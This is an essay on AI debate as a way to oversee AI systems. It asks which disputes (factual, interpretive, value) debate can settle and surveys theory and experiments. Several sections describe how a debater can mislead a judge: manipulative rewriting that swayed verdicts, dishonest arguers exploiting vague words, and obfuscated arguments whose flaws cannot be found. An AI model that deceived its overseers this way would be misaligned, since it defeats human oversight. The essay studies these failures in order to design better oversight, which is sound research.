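# Which disagreements AI debate can resolve: shared facts and differing values

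## What is AI debate, and what would it mean for it to settle a dispute?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Universities, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute have since worked on it.

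AI debate addresses the problem of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate or rank a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, the same procedure trains the model merely to sound truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

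Irving and colleagues describe the difficulty as a series of levels. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. At the next level, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed, and so might the replies to them. In a debate, the AI systems continue this exchange until they reach something the person can check.

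### The rules of the game

In a debate, both systems, often called Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so the two have nothing to gain from colluding to mislead the judge.

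The verdict then serves as a training signal. One model argues both sides of many debates and learns from the verdicts which ways of arguing win. This is self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Using one model also keeps the sides evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger, she could tell lies that Bob couldn't expose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version built at Google DeepMind. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker AI model votes eight times in place of the human judge. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

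In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In many experiments, researchers instead give one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They reason that if the honest side can beat any liar, a system trained hard enough to win will end up honest.

### An argument about a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and the judge now leans toward Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect a further statement to change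 the judge's mind.

A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would have to cover beaches, prices, flights and the time of year, with objections to each point and answers to each objection, which is more than anyone could read. The debate follows a single line through this tree of possible arguments. If Alice is a strong debater and picks her strongest objection to Bali, and even that fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too. This inference depends on the debaters keeping to their line. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii instead, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

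Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, retell the story with an assistant that knows its user's values. In one version, a debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other answers that the user prefers too hot to too cold. The first says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second replies that it is January. Both debaters treat the user's preference for heat over cold as a fact, like the date, and neither asks whether the user ought to have it. If the user had to travel with someone who hates hot weather, the two could accept every factual statement in the transcript and still want to go to different places.

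### The central claim

The game's usefulness depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The rules reward a debater for convincing the judge and don't directly reward truth, so honesty helps a debater win only if honest arguments are more convincing than dishonest ones.

An example in "AI safety via debate" shows why lying might be harder than exposing a lie. Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that a small patch of the picture is the cat's green eye. Bob claims the picture shows a dog, so he has to call the patch something else, and he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the patch. Bob now needs another lie to protect the first, and each new lie has to fit everything around it, while Alice needs to find only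 one place where his story does not fit.

If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither debater would gain by switching alone. They offer an analogy from complexity theory in support, but they regard the claim as an empirical one that could hold in one setting and fail in another.

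### Consultancy

To test whether the opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues established. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, tries to convince the judge of one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round of each contains the same amount of argument. But the judge hears from no one with a motive to expose the consultant's mistakes.

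Half of all consultants are therefore deliberately assigned to argue for something false. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training by human feedback, in which a rater faces one well-informed system and cannot tell whether it is honest. A real system might give the right answer far more than half the time. If debate beats consultancy, that shows an adversary is useful when the expert is unreliable, but not that debate beats every other source of advice.

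### Training a system and advising a person

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The debates happen during training, and the finished system only has to give its user an answer. Training depends on whether the verdicts reward the right behaviour over a very large number of debates, so a few bad verdicts may do little damage. Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their safety argument for an AI research assistant, used where a small share of errors would be tolerable. They have to assume that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough.

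The same format can help someone who wants to hear the arguments before making a decision. *Press Replay on Ethics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes a system called ADEPT, in which language models form an ethics panel and a log records every prompt, rebuttal and vote so that anyone can replay the debate. Its intended users include hospital boards and policy teams. The post also reports that swapping two of the panel's personas changed the arguments and alliances, even when the final policy choice stayed the same.

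For advice of this kind, the single case matters far more, because the board will decide only once and the people affected by its decision may not share the judge's values.

### What would count as settling a dispute?

Saying that a debate settled a dispute may mean only that the judge reached a verdict. The rules nearly guarantee a verdict, since the judge has to name a winner, but it can depend on things irrelevant to the question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 369 people who had each judged one AI debate about a detective story. Both debaters worked from the same story and could interpret its facts but not add to them. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a manipulative style, using padding, jargon, fallacies or an early framing meant to shape the judge's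 later thinking. Sometimes the rewritten side accused the real culprit, and sometimes it accused an innocent suspect. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary debates, though a better one to what a debater might learn to do if only winning mattered.

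In a more demanding sense, a debate settles a dispute only if the verdict is correct. Most experiments measure this, as the percentage of verdicts that are right. Irving and Askell explain that nobody can tell whether a debate found the right answer without an independent source of truth, so researchers should start with questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Michael and colleagues, using human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems, asked judges hard comprehension questions about stories the judges had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. Their human judges were right 41.3% of the time before an AI debate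 and 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement.

One might also require that any competent judge would have reached the same verdict. This adds little when a question has a known answer, because judges who are all correct will agree, but it matters more for other questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study of debate, lists among its possible uses solving a system of equations, choosing a restaurant and deciding which of two immigration policies is better for society. Any careful judge should give the same verdict on the equations. The choice of restaurant depends on the diner's taste, so it doesn't matter if another diner would have chosen differently. But an immigration policy affects many people, and if the verdict depends on which competent person happened to be judging, everyone else has little reason to accept it.

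Lastly, the people who disagreed may come to agree. AI debate is not designed to bring this about, since the debaters are AI systems trained to win, and the people in the dispute need not take part. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post announcing the paper of the same name, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. A jury's verdict can end a case without bringing the two parties any closer to agreement. Even if the people did agree, that would not show that the verdict was right, since two people can easily persuade each other of something false.

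Even if judges answer comprehension questions very accurately, therefore, we still don't know whether judges with different values would agree about immigration, or whether the people arguing about it would move closer together in their views. People who disagree because their values differ need to know both.

### One person's values or several people's

The early work on debate mostly set this problem aside. Irving and Askell write that they will focus mainly on aligning AI with the values of one individual, because that is already hard, though they consider groups important too. For an individual, they define the correct answer as the one the person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available, and as long as they liked to think. They identify this condition with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, but doubt that it is well defined for real people.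 Even at reflective equilibrium, they expect different individuals and cultures to go on disagreeing about which actions are good. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they would have the AI system choose an action that is reasonable under every competing view, or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could trust debate to tell cats from dogs but remain sceptical about complex moral questions, where it was unclear whether any argument would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. Later researchers have treated value judgements in different ways. Buhl and colleagues exclude them from their safety argument. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgements among the tasks that lack a known answer, where they see the greatest need for methods like debate.

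Whether debate can settle a dispute may depend on what the people involved already have in common. In *The limits of AI safety via debate*, Hobbhahn thought that debate works well when the judge and the debaters have a broadly similar understanding of the world, though he later largely withdrew the post's criticisms. If the same is true of values, debate suits people who share background values but read the same evidence differently, and it fails when their values differ. We can test this thesis with evidence and argument.

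## How do disagreements over facts, interpretation and values differ?

To test this thesis, we need to tell the kinds of disagreement apart. In an invented example, a city lowers the speed limit on one of its main roads, and injuries on the road fall from 40 a year to 30. Drivers make about 20,000 trips a day on the road, and each trip now takes one minute longer. Two residents disagree about whether the city should keep the new limit.

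The two residents might disagree about the figures. For example, the opponent might say that the police missed several injuries last year, or that the delay is really three minutes. This is a factual disagreement, a dispute over what is or was the case. Both residents know where to look for the answer, such as hospital records and journey times, and accepting the same figures would settle this disagreement.

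Or they might have an interpretive disagreement, in which both sides accept the evidence, here the injury figures, but disagree about what it shows. The supporter thinks the lower limit accounts for the whole drop of ten injuries. The opponent thinks it accounts for only five, and that the rest came from a mild winter or from chance. Each resident can still name something that would change their mind. If injuries fell just as sharply on similar roads where the limit stayed the same, the supporter ought to give the limit less credit. If injuries rose on those roads, the opponent ought to give it more.

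The interpretive dispute is also about a fact, since the limit either prevented ten injuries or it didn't. But nobody can look the answer up. The residents have to infer it, and careful people can draw different inferences from the same evidence. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from astronomy. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe expected the stars to look the same size all year, because in their theory the stars were always equally far away. Those who put the sun at the centre expected the same thing, because they thought the stars were too distant for the earth's movement to make a visible difference. Each side could count the stars' constant size as confirmation. To choose between the theories, they needed observations that the theories predicted differently, such as those of Venus.

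Now suppose the residents agree on the counts and that the limit prevented all ten injuries. The opponent may still want the old limit back because he thinks preventing ten injuries a year does not justify adding a minute to every trip. The supporter thinks it does. This is a value disagreement, a dispute over what matters or how much it matters. Both residents care about preventing injuries and getting home sooner, but they weigh the two differently.

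We can therefore classify a dispute by asking two questions. First, would it survive if the parties agreed on every fact, including facts about causes? If so, they disagree about values. If not, what evidence can they name that would change their minds? The disagreement is factual if the evidence would correct a figure or a record that one of them has wrong. It is interpretive if they already accept the same record and need something more to choose between two readings of it.

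Real arguments usually mix all three kinds of disagreement, and people do not always know which one divides them. The opponent might spend an hour arguing that the limit prevented only five injuries, lose the argument, and then say that ten would not have been enough either. In that case the residents were divided over how many prevented injuries would justify the limit, not over how many it prevented.

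### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Facts and Values* (1963), the philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to let the other's belief stand, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something more than the other does and neither is content to let the other's attitude stand. Stevenson's example is two men planning to have dinner together, one of whom wants to go to a restaurant the other dislikes. They cannot both have what they want, even if they share all their beliefs about the restaurant.

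In these terms, factual and interpretive disagreements are both disagreements in belief, and a value disagreement is a disagreement in attitude. The condition that neither person is content to leave the matter alone excludes people who merely differ in their attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson contrasted them with people who also have a reason to resolve the difference. Two diners who never eat together have no such reason, but the residents do, because the road can have only one speed limit.

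A disagreement about people's attitudes is a disagreement in belief, though it is easy to confuse with a disagreement in attitude. If one person believes that most voters favour a new tax and another believes that they don't, Stevenson says, the two disagree in belief, and they may feel the same way about the tax themselves. Likewise, our residents could use a survey to find out how many people in the city would accept an extra minute to prevent ten injuries, but the result would not settle whether the city ought to do what most people want.

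Stevenson's main example is a dispute over wages. A union says a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company disagrees. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's profits. But Stevenson argues that their disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is beside the point, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants. If the company comes to favor higher wages, the union will stop arguing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. If they agree on every belief either has raised and the company still refuses, neither will think the matter is closed.

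We often change our attitudes when we change our beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. Stevenson thought that we usually cannot tell at the start of an argument whether people who came to share all their beliefs would also come to share their attitudes. He wrote that two people with the same beliefs and no errors of reasoning could still disagree because of their temperaments, upbringing or social position, but he declined to say how likely this was in practice. He thought it useful to assume that facts will settle a dispute, because the assumption leads people to look for differences in their beliefs that they might otherwise miss, but he saw no good evidence that it is true.

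Stevenson also says that people who run out of relevant facts may play on each other's emotions, or may agree to go to arbitration because both would rather lose than stay deadlocked. An arbitrator's decision, like a jury's verdict, can end the dispute without changing anyone's mind about wages.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Suppose the supporter says the road was not safe under the old limit, and the opponent says it was. Both know that 40 people a year were getting hurt. The word "safe" is partly descriptive, since nobody could call a road safe if most of its users ended up in hospital, but it also expresses approval. It is therefore unclear whether the dispute is about facts or values.

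One answer is to split the word into two questions. We first ask how many people the road injures and how badly, and then whether that level of risk is acceptable. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that we cannot always do this. His example is the word "cruel", which the philosopher R. M. Hare seemed to divide into a description, causing deep suffering, and a judgement that the action is wrong. Putnam replies that this description does not match the actions we call cruel. Before anaesthesia, every surgeon caused terrible pain, but surgeons were not normally cruel. And someone who corrupts a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam thinks we can know which actions count as cruel only if we can see them from the point of view of someone who cares about cruelty.

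Putnam is probably right about "cruel", but some words divide into fact and value more easily than others. For most purposes, the residents can replace "safe" with a number of injuries and a question about whether that number is too high. "Harmful" is harder to divide. People may agree about how a minute's delay affects a driver, or how heavy traffic affects a child who can no longer cross the road alone, but disagree about whether either is harmed, because they have different ideas of what a good life includes. Even the count of 40 injuries depends on someone's decision to record a broken wrist but not a bad fright. Once the residents accept that decision, however, the count is an ordinary factual matter.

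### How much evidence is enough?

The residents' values may also affect how much evidence they ask for. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be very confident before we accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient, but we can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

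This makes some value disagreements look interpretive. Suppose both residents think there is an 80% chance that the limit prevented at least five injuries. The supporter, who is more worried about injuries than about delays, says the evidence is good enough, while the opponent says the city hasn't proved its case. They interpret the evidence in the same way but disagree about which mistake would be worse.

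An obvious objection to Rudner is that scientists could report the probability and let other people decide what to do about it. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what it is, and so still has to make a value judgement. This reply seems weak, because I can think rain is 80% likely without first deciding whether I have enough evidence to accept that figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

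A judge who must name the winner of an AI debate is in much the same position as a scientist who must accept or reject a hypothesis. If we also ask the judge for a probability, we can begin to separate what the judge believes from how much certainty the judge demands.

### Disputes about words

Some disputes continue after both sides agree on every fact about the road because they interpret a word differently, not because their values differ. Suppose residents are arguing about whether the new limit "worked". The supporter means that it reduced injuries, while the opponent means that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They could agree that it reduced injuries and that the delay outweighed this benefit, yet still disagree about whether it worked.

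Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to its side, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to dispute.

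Before we classify a dispute, we should ask the parties to restate it without the disputed word. If they then agree, they were only disputing the word's meaning. If they still disagree, they will have a better idea of what they disagree about.

Chalmers points out that the choice of a word can have serious consequences. Whether an act counts as murder may decide what happens to the accused, and people's attitude to an act may depend on whether their community calls it torture. If our invented city had money to repair only "dangerous" roads, residents who agreed about everything that happens on the road might still have good reason to argue about what "dangerous" means. But they would then be arguing about where the money should go, which may well depend on their values.

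### When people do not share standards of evidence

So far the residents have agreed about what counts as evidence. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, asks what happens when people don't. He begins with a man running errands who takes a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion says they should go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. This can settle the matter because both know the local streets and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. People also need to share procedures for resolving disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit last year can settle it by checking the record book, because both trust it.

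Fogelin argues that a deep disagreement arises when people's framework propositions clash, meaning the commitments they normally argue from and seldom argue about. One of his examples is the dispute over racial quotas in affirmative action. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they benefit some individuals who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Defenders reply that one group directed prejudice against another, so the injured group has a claim against the group that injured it. Both sides may accept the same history and statistics, but they disagree about whether groups can have moral claims or only individuals can. Fogelin saw no way to settle this, and he thought argument in such cases is impossible because people have nothing in common to appeal to.

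Fogelin's quota dispute would survive agreement on every fact he mentions, so we can class it as a value disagreement. But people may also lack common standards when they dispute facts. Fogelin borrows from Wittgenstein the example of people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. In our city, an opponent might believe that officials falsify every record they keep. No injury count will change his mind, and he may be unable to name any evidence that would. Yet he and the supporter may care equally about injuries and delays, in which case agreeing on the facts would end their dispute. Someone's inability to name evidence that would change their mind therefore does not show that a dispute is about values.

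Giving more data to someone who distrusts its source may even make things worse. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear the same source argue that humans are changing the climate. One thinks the source usually tells the truth and the other thinks it usually doesn't, so the same testimony moves them in opposite directions. Oktar and colleagues also suggest that when someone rejects a vaccine because they think science is corrupt, evidence about the honesty of science may do more good than evidence about the vaccine. People may therefore be able to resolve some disputes that look deep, if they share a way of checking the source.

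Other philosophers have questioned how much Fogelin showed. Godden's *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* discusses cases in which reason seems to help resolve a deep disagreement. Larry Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his radical claim that no rational process can. Even the modest claim is worrying for AI debate, because debaters can offer a judge only arguments. They cannot offer other experiences that might rationally change a person's mind, such as living for a year among people they disagree with.

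### Are disputes about values really disputes about facts?

Putnam's objection to the classification goes beyond words like "cruel". He argues that science itself depends on values, because scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and plausible. We cannot independently check whether these preferences lead to the truth, since we would have to use the same standards to judge the results. If the supporter prefers to explain the drop in injuries by one cause instead of three, she is relying on a value, even though what caused the drop is a factual question. Putnam accepts that the values we use to describe the world differ from ethical ones. But he argues that mathematical statements can be correct without describing any objects, and that the same may be true of statements about right and wrong.

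Irving and Askell write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that we cannot cleanly separate facts from values when we build machine learning models. For example, a system can follow a rule about how to treat people of different genders only if it can recognise gender. They cite a test of commercial gender classifiers in which the error rate was 1% for white men and as high as 34% for black women. A system that makes such errors could have the right rule and still treat many people wrongly.

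Moral realists object more directly. They hold that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If "The city ought to keep the limit" is one of these, then the residents' dispute over time and injuries is also factual, and it would end if they agreed on every fact, including the moral ones. Our test relies on the assumption that moral facts do not belong on the list, which a realist may fairly ask us to justify.

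Stevenson had an answer to some versions of this view. Suppose "good" means whatever most people would approve of if they knew its consequences. Then we could in principle find out what is good by taking a vote. But someone with a low opinion of the majority would deny that the vote settled anything, and Stevenson thought this person would not be misusing the word. The definition takes democratic ideals for granted. This argument is good against that definition, but much weaker against realists who think no vote or experiment could reveal moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers still dispute whether moral disagreement is a conflict of beliefs or of attitudes.

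I do not think we need to resolve whether moral facts exist in order to study AI debate. A debater has to lead the judge from things the judge already accepts to a conclusion, so the practical question is whether the parties and the judge share starting points that could settle the dispute. If moral facts exist but the residents have no common way of discovering them, a debate will help them no more than if there were none. Irving and Askell similarly write that, whether or not some actions are objectively good, objective goodness is not yet available as a target for training an AI system.

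This reply also greatly weakens Putnam's objection. If both residents prefer simple explanations, they can use simplicity to settle what caused the drop in injuries, even though it is a value. People can argue about ethical values in the same way. Suppose the opponent once supported a lower limit on another road, where it caused longer delays and prevented fewer injuries. The supporter can ask him what is different about this road. If he can't think of anything, his own commitments give him a reason to change his mind.

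But this reply means that we can't tell whether debate will settle a dispute just by asking whether it is about facts or values. The opponent who distrusts every official record may be harder to persuade than the one who supported the lower limit elsewhere. Shared values aren't always enough, either. Both residents care about injuries and time, but this doesn't help them unless they also have some way of weighing one against the other, and often they will find out whether they do only by arguing.

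The realist can also fairly object that the reply changes the subject from truth to agreement. Suppose both residents think that injuries to cyclists don't matter. They could easily settle their dispute by counting only the injuries to everyone else, and a judge who shared their view would accept the result. The realist would say that all three had made a terrible mistake.

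## Why should debate find the truth when judge and debaters share common ground?

Researchers who study the theory of debate want verdicts to be true as well as agreed on. They assume that the judge and both debaters accept the same starting points and that those starting points are correct. They ask whether the debater with the right answer can always win, even if the judge could not have found that answer alone.

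### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues picture all the possible debates on a question as a tree. The judge reads only one path through it, such as the argument about Alaska and Bali. If debaters can choose from ten statements at every turn, a debate of six statements can go a million different ways.

They compare this with the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on every way the game could continue, which nobody can survey. But a novice can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score. If White played as well as anyone could and still lost, White was already losing at the start, and the novice can learn this without understanding the moves. A game between beginners would be much poorer evidence about the opening. A debate between strong opponents can give a judge the same kind of evidence as a game between strong players does.

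Some arguments don't seem to branch. A proof may have 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. One debater can state what the first 500 steps establish, and the other has to say whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They then split the disputed half the same way. After about ten splits, they are arguing about a single step.

### Which questions could a judge decide this way?

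To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A program that tries every setting of a row of switches does not qualify, because each additional switch doubles the work.

Without help, this judge can answer the questions in the class P, which are those a program can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the questions for which someone can prove a "yes" with evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be very hard to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table, but it is easy to check a finished seating plan. For questions like this, the judge needs only one adviser, who provides the evidence.

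An opponent lets the judge answer harder questions. Suppose the question is whether Alice has a move in some game that defeats every reply. There may be too many replies to check, but if Bob plays perfectly, the judge only has to check the one he chooses. Longer debates add more layers, such as whether Alice has a first move that leaves her a winning second move whatever Bob replies. Questions with a fixed number of these layers make up what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy.

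If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. The proof uses a known way to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of moves and replies, followed by a test that runs in polynomial time. The debaters play out the chain and the judge runs the test. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no.

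Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues treat the result only as an analogy for debates with human judges, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has a test that never goes wrong.

### A liar counts the primes

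Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a very large range. As a smaller example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number in the range.

Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her two numbers don't add up to seven, the judge will notice. If they do, at least one of them must be false, and Bob challenges a half with a false count. Alice then has to divide that half.

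| Range | True number of primes | Alice's claim | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, for instance by claiming five in the lower half, but Bob would have challenged that count instead. If she had said at the start that there were six primes, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

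The judge checked four sums and one number. A range of about a million numbers would take only 20 sums, because each challenge halves the range. The judge also never had to find out whether 11 or 13 is prime.

### What the judge has to accept

In this debate the judge could test 15 directly. When a dispute depends on a document or a photograph, the judge needs to know that neither debater has faked it. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The resident who believes that officials falsify every record poses a similar problem. Even if the debaters traced the whole dispute about the speed limit to one hospital form, he would reject it.

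The judge must also get the last step right, though this doesn't always take expertise. Someone who has never heard of a functor may still see that one statement about functors follows from three others that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues worry more about premises that the debaters both accept but the judge rejects. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's best refutation may depend on one of these premises.

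Everyone also has to accept the rule for combining small answers into a large one, which in the prime debate is addition. Suppose a judge thinks primes above 10 are more important and counts them twice. The judge would get eight for the whole range, so an honest Alice who said six would lose. This could happen even if the judge were right about every individual number.

Nobody counts primes like that, but people do combine other things differently. In the road example, the lower limit prevents ten injuries a year and adds about 122,000 hours of driving. Debaters could trace both figures back to individual records, and the judge could check each step. But whether to keep the limit also depends on how many extra hours of driving are worth accepting to prevent one injury. If the answer is more than about 12,000, the limit is worth keeping. The two residents choose different numbers, and debaters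 would need some further common ground to argue that either is right.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Purely factual debates can fail too, even if everyone accepts the rules. Bob beat Alice because he always knew which half contained the lie. A debater with unlimited computing power would always know this, but a real debater might not.

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the debaters. The questions were short, tricky physics problems. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. At first, dishonest debaters often avoided questions about the weak parts of their arguments, so the researchers made the two sides narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, much as Bob did with the primes.

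Dishonest debaters then took advantage of vague words. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that two of them are "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but the debater gets a total of five only by also counting 5 in the lower half. The researchers therefore introduced cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it knows which meaning will be convenient. In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time.

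They had no such remedy for arguments that neither debater fully understood. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the other side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

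Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020) and reported that they had no solution. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. If each challenge halves the search, he may have to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row.

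Bob could tell the judge about the quick test, and that would probably work here. The perpetual motion argument might also have won the debate about the pipes. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one small claim that the judge could check. If the judge has to decide which of two large arguments is better overall, debate loses much of its appeal for subjects the judge does not understand.

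One could instead make Alice write out her whole argument, as in a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024. This avoids obfuscation, but according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument short enough for an AI system to check may become impossibly long when broken into steps that a person can check.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

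Prover-estimator debate is the newer protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a claim she thinks he misjudged, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she predicted its direction.

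Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true but says the whole argument fails. Alice gains much only if she finds an estimate that is badly wrong. But whichever part she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

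Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs comparable computing effort and keeps her from profiting, on average, from false answers. But the bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 64 with two claims and about a billion with ten. Developers also can't build this Bob by following the proof, because its procedure requires the true answers at every step. Training would have to find him some other way. Since the guarantee is about averages, it is more useful for training a system than for a hospital board that will hold a single debate.

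An honest Alice can also have trouble if her conclusion needs all ten parts of her argument to be true. Even when they are, Bob can express a little doubt about each one and conclude that the whole argument fails, which makes her argument look just like the obfuscated one. To win, she needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cannot weaken the conclusion much.

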